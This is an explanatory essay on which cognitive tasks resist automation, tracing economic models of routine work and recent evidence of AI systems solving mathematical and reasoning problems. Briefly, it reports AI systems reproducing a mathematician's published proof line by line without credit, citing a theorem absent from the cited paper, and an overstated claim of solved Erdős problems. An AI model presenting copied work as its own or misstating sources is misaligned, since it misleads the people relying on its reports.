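# Which cognitive tasks resist automation: novel problems, judgement and purpose

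## Why were judgement and novel problem-solving expected to stay human?

The automation of cognitive work is the transfer of thinking tasks, such as calculating, translating, diagnosing or proving, from people to machines. It became widespread in the second half of the twentieth century, when computers took over payroll, filing and arithmetic. For most of the time since then, economists have roughly agreed that machines would take over work that follows rules and people would keep the rest, above all solving new problems and exercising judgement. That division does not predict the pattern seen by late 2026, when machines had proved open conjectures in mathematics but still failed at a good deal of ordinary professional work.

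A task is a unit of work with an identifiable result, such as a reconciled account, a translated letter or a diagnosis. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over half of them without eliminating the job. A machine automates a task when it does the task to the required standard without a person doing it too. If it only makes a person faster or better, it is assisting them. The machine need not work the way a person would. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gives the example of cash machines, which replaced much of what bank tellers did although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation.

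A narrow machine, such as a chess program, does one kind of task. A language model is a program that produces text and code. Engineers train it on large amounts of text, and then on tasks with feedback. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a way to execute code, so that it can take a step, receive the result and take another step. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever found the proof.

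People say that a task "resists automation" in three different situations. Sometimes no machine can do the task. In 2003, by Autor and colleagues' account, this was true of understanding conversational speech, because software could recognise little more than words and short phrases. Sometimes a machine can do the task, but not dependably or cheaply enough to be worthwhile. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, give the example of eighteenth-century cotton production, which was at first mechanised only in Britain because British wages were high relative to the price of machinery. And sometimes a machine could do the task well and cheaply, but a law, a professional rule or a customer requires a person. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the preparation of a tax return into tasks such as reviewing the client's documents,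 computing the taxable income and authorising the return for submission. Authorising the return takes little time or skill, but a person has to be responsible for it.

People traditionally expected judgement and novel problem-solving to stay human because they thought machines could not do them, whatever anyone paid or permitted. As machines improve, they can do more tasks, usually at lower cost, but improvement does not remove a rule that requires a human signature.

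### Work that follows rules

Autor and colleagues compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Like the loom, the computers of 2003 executed stored instructions quickly and accurately, but someone had to write instructions for every contingency. The economists therefore called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to put them into code.

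Whether a task is routine doesn't depend on how dull or difficult it is. Multiplying long numbers is routine, even though people find it hard. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were classed as non-routine, although most adults find them easy. Non-routine cognitive tasks included those that required flexibility, creativity, general problem-solving and complex communication. The three economists wrote that very few programs could draw inferences from models, "solve novel problems" or form persuasive arguments.

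They then worked out how cheap computers would affect wages. In their model, the economy produces output Q from routine and non-routine inputs. Routine input comes from routine labour R or computers C, which can replace each other one for one. Only people can supply the non-routine input, N.

Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. The price of computers falls as engineers improve them, which the model takes as given. A computer does exactly what a routine worker does, so no firm pays the worker more than the computer costs. As computers get cheaper, the routine wage therefore falls, while the non-routine wage rises.

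If b = 0.5 and k is the amount of routine input per unit of non-routine labour, an extra unit of routine input adds 0.5/√k to output, and an extra unit of non-routine labour adds 0.5 × √k. Firms buy computers until the last one adds just what it costs. At a price of 0.5, they stop at k = 1. If the price halves to 0.25, they buy until k = 4.

| | Computer price 0.5 | Computer price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
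| Routine wage | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Routine input per unit of non-routine labour (k) | 1 | 4 |
| Non-routine wage | 0.5 | 1 |

The non-routine wage doubles, although the workers are no more skilled than before, because each has four times as much cheap calculation and retrieval to work with. A lawyer benefits in much the same way when searching past cases costs almost nothing. But some workers lose income. Someone who can supply either three units of routine work or one unit of non-routine work starts in routine work and earns 1.5. After the price of routine work falls, it would bring in only 0.75, so this person switches to non-routine work and earns 1, which is still less than before.

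Non-routine workers benefit in the model because C, the computer term, appears only in the first bracket. If the formula also had a term beside N for machines that could do non-routine work one for one, the non-routine wage would be held down like the routine wage, because no firm would pay a person more than the machine's price. The model gives no reason why C should appear only in the first bracket, so that reason had to come from a claim about computers.

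The claim held up well over the last four decades of the century. The economists tested it with the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles, for which government examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They matched the ratings to data on who held which job from 1960 to 1998, and measured each kind of task by its position in the 1960 distribution, with 50 as the average. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points, while analytic non-routine work rose by 6.8 and interactive non-routine work, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. Industries with ten percentage points more routine work in 1960 had about 13 points more on-the-job computer use by 1997, though routine work explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. The economists estimated that shifts in tasks could account for 60 percent of the swing in demand towards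 college graduates.

All of this evidence concerns computers that run explicit programs, and the economists were careful not to generalise beyond them. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and noted in a footnote that neural networks, then under development, had so far played little part. Later readers who remembered the category tended to forget the qualifier "yet".

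### Knowing more than one can tell

The rules for some tasks are hard to write down because people rely on know-how they cannot fully put into words, called tacit knowledge. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and pointed out that studying the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Autor and colleagues had tacit knowledge in mind when they defined non-routine tasks.

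A decade later Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, developed the remark into a general account of what computers had and had not done. A programmer must understand each step of a procedure before writing it out, so tasks that people understood only tacitly could not be programmed. Autor's examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a mixing bowl, identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis about a poorly understood phenomenon. He also explained why computers are good at what people find hard. People invented the tools of formal reasoning, so its rules are already written down. Common sense, intuition, creativity and judgement evolved, and someone would have to reverse engineer them before they could be programmed.

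This step made new problems and judgement look safe from automation, because it put the scientist's hunch in the same class as the egg. Judgement here has its everyday meaning of deciding well when no rule settles the matter. Economists have since given the word a narrower meaning, deciding how good or bad each possible outcome of an action would be. They distinguish it from prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as the probability of an outcome.

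Labour market trends at the time mostly fit Autor's view. Four groups of middle-skill occupations, in sales, office work, production and machine operation, fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, while jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew. But growth in highly skilled jobs slowed sharply after 2000, which did not fit. Autor thought it unlikely that machines had begun to replace professionals, because investment in computers and software had dropped at the same time. He suspected the collapse of the technology bubble instead, but admitted that he lacked strong evidence.

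He saw two ways in which engineers get around the paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings until the task becomes routine. In warehouses run by Kiva Systems, a robotics firm that Amazon bought in 2012, robots carried whole shelves across a level floor to human packers, so the work needed human dexterity only at the start and end. The Google car of 2014 relied, in effect, on a hand-made map, and needed its human operator to take over when the road did not match it.

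The other way, which changed the argument, is to let the machine learn from examples. Autor gives the example of an engineer who wants a program to recognise chairs. The traditional approach is to define a chair as something with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but plenty of chairs have no back and some have no legs. With a learning program, the engineer instead collects pictures and labels each one as a chair or not. The program contains a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, which it uses to guess the label for a picture. A training procedure compares the guess with the correct label and shifts the numbers slightly to make the guess less wrong. After enough rounds, the program can sort new pictures, even though nobody has stated the rule for chairs or needed to know it.

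Language models learn to write by the same method. During training, the model guesses the next word of a text, compares its guess with the actual word and adjusts. Any page of text can therefore supply examples with the answers attached. The model can learn from persuasive writing even though the people who wrote it may be unable to explain how they did it. Further training rewards the model for successful attempts at tasks where a person or an automated check can tell success from failure.

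So a program can now learn from examples, or from having its attempts scored, without being given the rules. Frey and Osborne recognised this in 2013, writing that computers do well where the criteria for success are quantifiable and easy to evaluate. They cited translation, where Google could measure its software against the United Nations documents that experts translate into six languages.

This is a much weaker requirement than writing out the method, and it changes which tasks ought to count as hard to automate. An unproved conjecture is a stated problem, meaning one that someone else has already posed and that has a known standard for a correct answer. A proof checker can test any number of attempted proofs, which leaves the work open to automation even though mathematicians cannot say how they find proofs and Polanyi's argument would therefore make it look as safe as any work. Establishing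 that a piece of work is correct or good enough is called verification, and tacit skill offers little protection where verification is easy. A corporate strategy is much harder to verify, since its merits may stay in dispute for years after everyone has acted on it.

Autor himself made a weaker claim in 2014, when he called the obstacles to replacing workers in tasks that demand flexibility, judgement and common sense "immense".

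### How researchers drew up the lists

Once machine learning had blurred the line between routine and non-routine work, predicting which work was safe from automation required a new way of sorting it. Frey and Osborne, at Oxford, kept the 2003 formula but replaced routine labour with labour "susceptible" to computers, which they took to include almost any task with enough data. They expected three bottlenecks to limit automation for the next decade or two: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

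They counted creativity among the three, though they thought generating novelty was not particularly difficult. Programs already composed music in the style of particular composers and made drawings that galleries exhibited. The obstacle, they thought, was stating what people value clearly enough to guide a program, especially when values vary between cultures and change over time. This is Polanyi's difficulty again, applied to the standard for judging a work instead of the method for making it. The argument has the same weakness, because a system can learn people's tastes from examples of what they like without anyone stating them.

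To quantify the bottlenecks, the two researchers took 702 occupations from a US government database that describes the tasks and abilities each one involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and labelled each by hand, 1 if computers could do all of its tasks given enough data and 0 if not. They described every occupation by nine traits, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels of the 70 from their traits, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702. Occupations above 0.7, which the researchers called high risk, held 47 percent of US employment. Those below 0.3 held 33 percent, and the remaining 19 percent were in between.

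The famous 47 percent is the share of employment in occupations that machines could potentially take over, "perhaps over the next decade or two", with no allowance for cost, regulation or public resistance. To check the classifier's accuracy, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, a hundred times over. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this score measured only how well the classifier reproduced their own labels. The test would not have caught a mistaken belief shared by everyone who did the labelling, for instance that originality keeps computers out.

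The method's estimates sometimes conflict with the two researchers' own analysis. In the body of the paper, they wrote that most of software engineers' work might soon be computerisable, since large collections of code would let algorithms learn to write programs. But the appendix gives developers of software applications a 0.042 probability of computerisation, close to that of mathematicians (0.047), writers (0.038) and lawyers (0.035). The classifier used only the nine traits, and programming resembles other safe-looking work on those traits.

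The OECD paper *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* asked AI experts about roughly 100 individual skills and abilities rather than whole occupations. The experts judged that machines could now replicate several high-level cognitive skills. High-skilled occupations still came out as less at risk, because they also require skills that remain bottlenecks to automation. Even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills were highly automatable, so whole jobs look much less likely to disappear than the Oxford figure had suggested.

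After ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated tasks for their exposure to language models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People and, separately, OpenAI's model GPT-4 did the rating. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes. The paper estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half. It did not forecast when, or whether, employers would adopt the technology.

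Exposure in this sense mixes assistance with automation, because it includes tasks that people still do but finish in half the time. It also depends heavily on what software is assumed to accompany the model. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs. The figure rose to just over 46 percent when the estimate included software that people had built around the models or probably would build.

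### What became of the forecasts

Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-skill, low-wage work in the near future, with well-paid and well-educated workers the least affected. Later measures of exposure to AI show almost the reverse. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues compared measures from many studies and found that they converge on high-wage occupations. They also criticised the measures for capturing only what is technically feasible and leaving out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine adoption. The reversal therefore concerns what AI can do and is much weaker evidence of who will lose work.

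The idea that creative work would resist automation for decades has also held up poorly. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, demand on online labour markets for skills that machines could easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. Frey and Osborne had given writers a 0.038 probability of automation. They had also cited mathematicians' tasks as a model of creative intelligence, and mathematicians now work alongside systems that settle open conjectures. Each score covers all of an occupation's tasks together, and there are still writers and mathematicians, so this does not show that the scores themselves were wrong. But the reasoning behind them was wrong, because the need for originality did not keep machines from doing these tasks.

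The forecast looks better for office and administrative support, one of the big groups that Frey and Osborne put at high risk, where the clearest change has since appeared. Dominski and colleagues had three language models rate 99,157 small pieces of work at four stages of AI, from the time before chatbots to the agents of 2026. For each piece, the models estimated how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish it to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person kept an advantage through physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgement. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a single score and compared the rise in each occupation's score with US employment up to June 2026. Like the earlier exposure scores, this score does not by itself distinguish automation from assistance.

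Occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall, but their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure. Most of this decline was in office and customer service work. Technical occupations, where AI had advanced the most, contributed little to it. Unemployment among these young people did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers rather than laying people off. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and other economists attribute it to remote work or to a downturn that began before ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues did not present their 2023 exposure figures as a forecast that professions would shrink, and such a forecast would so far be wrong.

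### A list of human capabilities

Lists of work expected to resist automation continue to appear. The most prominent recent one comes from a study announced by MIT Sloan (2025), in which Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon asked which human capabilities make up for AI's shortcomings. They identified five groups, abbreviated as EPOCH: empathy and emotional intelligence; presence, networking and connectedness; opinion, judgement and ethics; creativity and imagination; and hope, vision and leadership.

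MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* describes the procedure, which starts from the same kind of government data as the earlier lists. Loaiza and Rigobon grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 750 clusters of similar work, such as reviewing designs, whether for games or engravings. They scored each cluster for its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation (their word for assistance), and its reliance on capabilities that AI lacks, which they called its EPOCH score. They then compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2016 to 2024. All five groups of capabilities were associated with growing employment, hope most strongly and opinion next. High scores for both automation and augmentation were associated with falling employment, and they attributed the augmentation result to firms producing more without hiring. That result fits poorly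 with the 2003 model, in which cheap assistance raises demand for the people it assists.

The phrase "capabilities that AI lacks" is a problem because the study does not test whether AI lacks them. It assumes that AI cannot infer from small datasets, cannot extrapolate far beyond its training data and struggles with responsibility, and a task gets its protective score by involving a trait on the list. Frey and Osborne built originality into their nine traits in much the same way.

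The employment figures cannot fill the gap. Most of the period from 2016 to 2024 came before capable language models, and Autor documented that managerial and professional work had been growing since at least 1979. Employment in work that calls for leadership and judgement would probably have grown in those years whether or not a future machine could do it. The study supports only the more modest claim that employers were hiring people for this kind of work when machines were not yet an alternative.

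In *The EPOCH of AI*, a set of slides from May, Rigobon (2026) partly answered the objection. Beside each shortcoming he listed what machine learning can do about it. Built-in assumptions let a program learn from small data. Where a problem has several justifiable outcomes, alignment training adjusts a system towards those its makers prefer. Subjective beliefs can be addressed by filtering the data or keeping a person in the loop. For most of the entries, Rigobon noted that somebody must impose the remedy from outside. Unlike the claim about inability, this means that a machine may produce the right behaviour, though the standard for "right" still comes from a person.

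### Four degrees of novelty

Much of the confusion in these forecasts comes from the word "novel", which Autor and colleagues did not define and which can mean at least four different things.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a familiar problem. A bank clerk might read a cheque in unfamiliar handwriting, or a lawyer might draft a common kind of contract for an unusual client. In 2003 this was enough to make a task non-routine, because no programmer could list all the cases in advance. But systems that learn from examples normally work on cases they have not seen before. Frey and Osborne could already report that engineers had made great progress on reading handwriting and driving, which had once been thought impossible to automate.

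Finding a new solution to a stated problem comes further along. Everyone agrees on what would count as an answer, but nobody has found one. Examples include open conjectures and a bug that no engineer at the company has been able to fix, provided that a test fails while the bug is present. The method may be entirely unknown, but a machine can still work on the problem because it can tell when an attempt has failed and try again.

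Coming up with a new question or concept takes more than the ability to prove things. Someone must first think a conjecture worth making, and sometimes must invent the concept needed to express it. The official task list for mathematicians that Frey and Osborne quoted combines both kinds of work, since it includes extending knowledge in traditional areas such as algebra and also "developing new principles". Researchers call the ability to tell which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile "research taste". A proof checker cannot assess these judgements, and it may take decades to learn whether they were right. Frey and Osborne thought creativity was hard to automate because it is difficult to specify what people value. That difficulty is much greater here than for songs or drawings, where there are many examples of what people like.

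The last degree is a new purpose. A new question usually serves an existing end, such as curing a disease or understanding prime numbers. But people also sometimes adopt a new end, occasionally when all the evidence around them seemed to weigh against it. Loaiza and Rigobon cited women's suffrage and the civil rights movement as examples, where conviction won out over the status quo. Loaiza explained that people sometimes act because, on principle, a thing "should be done".

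Polanyi's argument hardly applies here, because nobody doubts that a machine could print the sentence "women should vote", or organise a campaign if told to. The doubt is whether a machine could have women's suffrage as its own purpose, or whether every purpose it pursues must come from outside, like the entries on Rigobon's slide. That depends on what "its own" means, and the phrase has several senses.

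## Can machines solve problems that nobody has solved before?

Language models learn from text that people have already written, so many critics conclude that the models can only recombine their training data. Since 2021, critics have summed up this view in the phrase "stochastic parrots". If they are right, machines should do well on problems that resemble solved ones and fail on problems that need an idea nobody has written down.

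The claim that models only reuse existing work has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, a model retrieves existing solutions and changes little besides the wording, which researchers can test by setting problems whose solutions have never appeared anywhere. On the broad reading, every ingredient of a model's solution comes from earlier work, even if nobody had combined the ingredients before. This is hard to refute, but it is also true of much of the mathematics that people produce. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change of method that everyone had missed. Because this limit applies equally to human mathematicians, it gives no reason to expect that problem-solving will remain a human task.

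The narrow reading fits at least one well-known case. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them and records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

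### Learning an unfamiliar game

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition a superb chess program may have very little intelligence, because its skill at that one task can come from built-in knowledge or millions of practice games. Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test intelligence in this sense. A player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that now runs the tests, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

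The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays them, explains that each game runs on a 64-by-64 grid and that the player has to discover by trial and error both what its moves do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways, so the player must also plan with what it has learned. The organisers do not release 110 of the 135 games to the general public.

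A player's score depends on how many moves it makes compared with people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so a player that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets one percent. When the test came out, people could solve every game and the strongest models scored under 1%. A model that finished some levels with many wasted moves would also have scored close to zero, so the low scores show that the models learned inefficiently but don't show that they never finished a level.

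*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reduces time, computing and risk to a single count of moves, a choice it calls "opinionated". This makes it possible to compare machines with people. But the score ignores how much computing a machine does before each move, and a machine can save moves by doing an enormous amount.

Scores rose quickly, but the size of the rise depends on the test setup. A model normally handles one request at a time, and according to ARC Prize, the standard setup lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, where the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI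 number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% on the standard setup, which made the improvement between the two models look larger than it was.

By 20 November ARC Prize's *Results* listed adapted-setup scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for the best models from Google and Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported standard-setup scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The standard scores are better for comparing different companies' models, because the conditions are the same. The adapted scores seem fairer for comparing machines with people, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

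GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that it had turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand of its own. People had already solved all of these games, but the model could not have retrieved the answers to the ones that the organisers had withheld. Developers could still study the 25 public games and train a model on others like them, so the result may show quick learning within a familiar type of task more than a general ability to learn.

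### Ten problems that were not on the internet

Research mathematics is a harder test, but most of the evidence comes from announcements by AI companies. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains of "severe reporting bias", because companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much help people gave. A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried ten or a thousand, and its model is a hundred times more reliable in the first case. For some of the answers in OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, which covered the first batch of problems from a testing project run by mathematicians, people picked the best of a few attempts. Recognising the right attempt takes expertise, so in those cases people did part of the work.

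The organisers ran the second batch themselves to avoid these difficulties. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they asked mathematicians for problems that had come up in their own research, that they had already solved in at most eight pages, and whose solutions had never appeared online. The contributors could discuss the problems with an AI system only under an agreement that it would retain no data. In April, several strong public models attempted each problem with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten that the organisers eventually chose.

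Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem once, with a short prompt. The other three were ProofCouncil from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. These are harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and combine its outputs. The organisers ran all four on their own cloud account, allowed 24 hours and gave no help. They then replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each of the 39 solutions to two or three of 30 expert referees, who graded it as they would a journal submission. A solution passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

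| Field of the problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | minor | minor | minor | rejected |
| Discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | rejected |
| Discrete probability | minor | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Metric geometry | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Stochastic equations | flawless | rejected | rejected | rejected |
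| Lattice theory | no answer | flawless | flawless | rejected |
| Combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| Matroids | rejected | major | rejected | rejected |
| Algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | rejected |
| Von Neumann algebras | major | rejected | major | rejected |
| Problems passed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil gave no answer on the lattice problem because of repeated server errors, and the Princeton team reported faults that corrupted part of its run. Elaborate harnesses helped but cost more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system cost about $350 a problem, compared with about $12 for the single query to ChatGPT, which solved four of the nine problems that both systems answered.

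The solutions vary greatly in originality. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the geometry problem, had recently proved a 50-year-old conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He restated it for a different kind of map, so that no system could simply cite his theorem, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, but their solutions are well described as recombination, since all three translated his published proof, in places line by line and down to the labels in his diagrams. None of them gave him proper credit. Abouzaid and colleagues write that referees would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission.

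It describes the solution to the problem on stochastic equations less well. The three mathematicians who posed it needed four to five weeks and a mixture of specialities to prove that a certain randomly disturbed equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route for $313, using a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a way they had not. It also established a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless. On the lattice problem, which had taken its two authors four to five months of serious work, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found a complete proof for $11. It followed the same general strategy as the authors' proof, but that proof was unpublished.

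Where the systems failed, the referees often found that they had written out the routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments". On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that is not in it and that was practically the statement the system had to prove. On the probability problem, the human authors thought their main contribution was noticing a link with an old conjecture in combinatorics. None of the four systems noticed this link, though ProofCouncil proved part of the result by other means and the referees judged that work new.

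Ten problems are a small sample. The organisers made the batch harder than an average research question by dropping problems that could be settled from the literature, but easier by requiring a proof of at most eight pages. Scores were higher on a third batch in October. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the other three systems solved four, three and none.

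### Problems that were still open

Every First Proof problem had already been solved, but Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom built a test from unsolved ones. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his website that were open in August 2026, each interesting enough that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, the proof checker, on a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures and the other four settled none.

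In further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, including one that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18, and concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every total from 0 to 15 in exactly one way. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have it, and their largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best construction people had found brought it down to about 0.22 × 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^n. It succeeded in two of four attempts, at a cost of $405 and $1,384.

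The narrow reading cannot explain these solutions, because the conjectures were open. The repeated runs are further evidence against it. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and proved another in all four. On a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski found three distinct arguments among the disproofs and three among the proofs. A model reciting a lost paper would probably give the same argument each time. Still, 63 of the 68 conjectures remain open, although Astra tried most of them several times.

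Bloom's list is a selection of hard problems, and ordinary conjectures are much easier. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI models in up to three rounds, each typically costing a dollar or two. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed these and judged 84% correct. If those reviews were right, the models settled just over half of the 200 conjectures, but no expert checked the results, so the true figure could be lower.

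Much of this work was not very original. The model classified about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that survived review as examples that a specialist would try early on, and the rest as standard constructions. Some only exploited a gap in the wording. One model's counterexample to a conjecture in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture was surely meant to exclude. The few counterexamples from the third round took more ingenuity. For everyday conjectures, then, the critics are partly right about how the machines succeed. But working mathematicians had thought these conjectures worth publishing and had not settled them, so evidently nobody had searched thoroughly through the standard methods.

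### Three results and who did what

How many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. In 1946 Erdős showed that a suitable square grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for every positive number ε, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed positive ε, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

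People contributed the question and the existing theory, and the model contributed the solution. He (2026) explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the model used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of problem did not usually use. The mathematician Will Sawin later found a better proof. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers notes that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thinks it right that no human received credit for the solution. On the broad reading, the disproof is a recombination of a kind many mathematicians would be proud of. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress because many of its problems are obscure, but he counts this result among those that mark a watershed.

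The second result comes from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins every point of a network, such as the least cable that connects a group of towns. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. No method can do better in general, because it has to look at each link at least once. In the 1990s David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method that achieves this on average by making random choices, but nobody knew whether a method could do it without chance. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted them on his blog as stating that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

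The third is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it for newcomers by imagining that each whole number x has an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number this would give by not much more than the square root of n. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis is true.

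On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, written as about 17 million lines of Lean code. It also proves a more general version of the hypothesis. By the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed that the code passed Lean's checks. Yates (2026) adds in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that other mathematicians independently ran the code through several different checking programs, and that these checks also confirmed that it states the real hypothesis, not a doctored one. Experts could make little sense of Alpöge's prose outline, so at first they relied on the Lean code alone.

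The work was shared more evenly here than in the other two cases. Quanta Magazine judged that, unlike other recent results from AI, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had worked together for months but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". By his account, an early step derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem, and the full proof chains together dozens of such arguments. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the proof contains more or less all the number theory of the past 50 years. If it recombines existing ideas, it does so on a scale nobody had managed before, and nobody who knew those ideas had been able to prove the hypothesis.

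All three results might reflect something peculiar to mathematics and its neighbours. Theoretical physics is close to mathematics but relies more on approximation and physical insight. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, so it is a small piece of research. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The test scored only final answers, so a model could reach one by faulty reasoning, but it is unlikely to do so 49 times. Because the human contributors had already done the calculations, the test is closer to First Proof than to the Riemann hypothesis.

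### Search with a check

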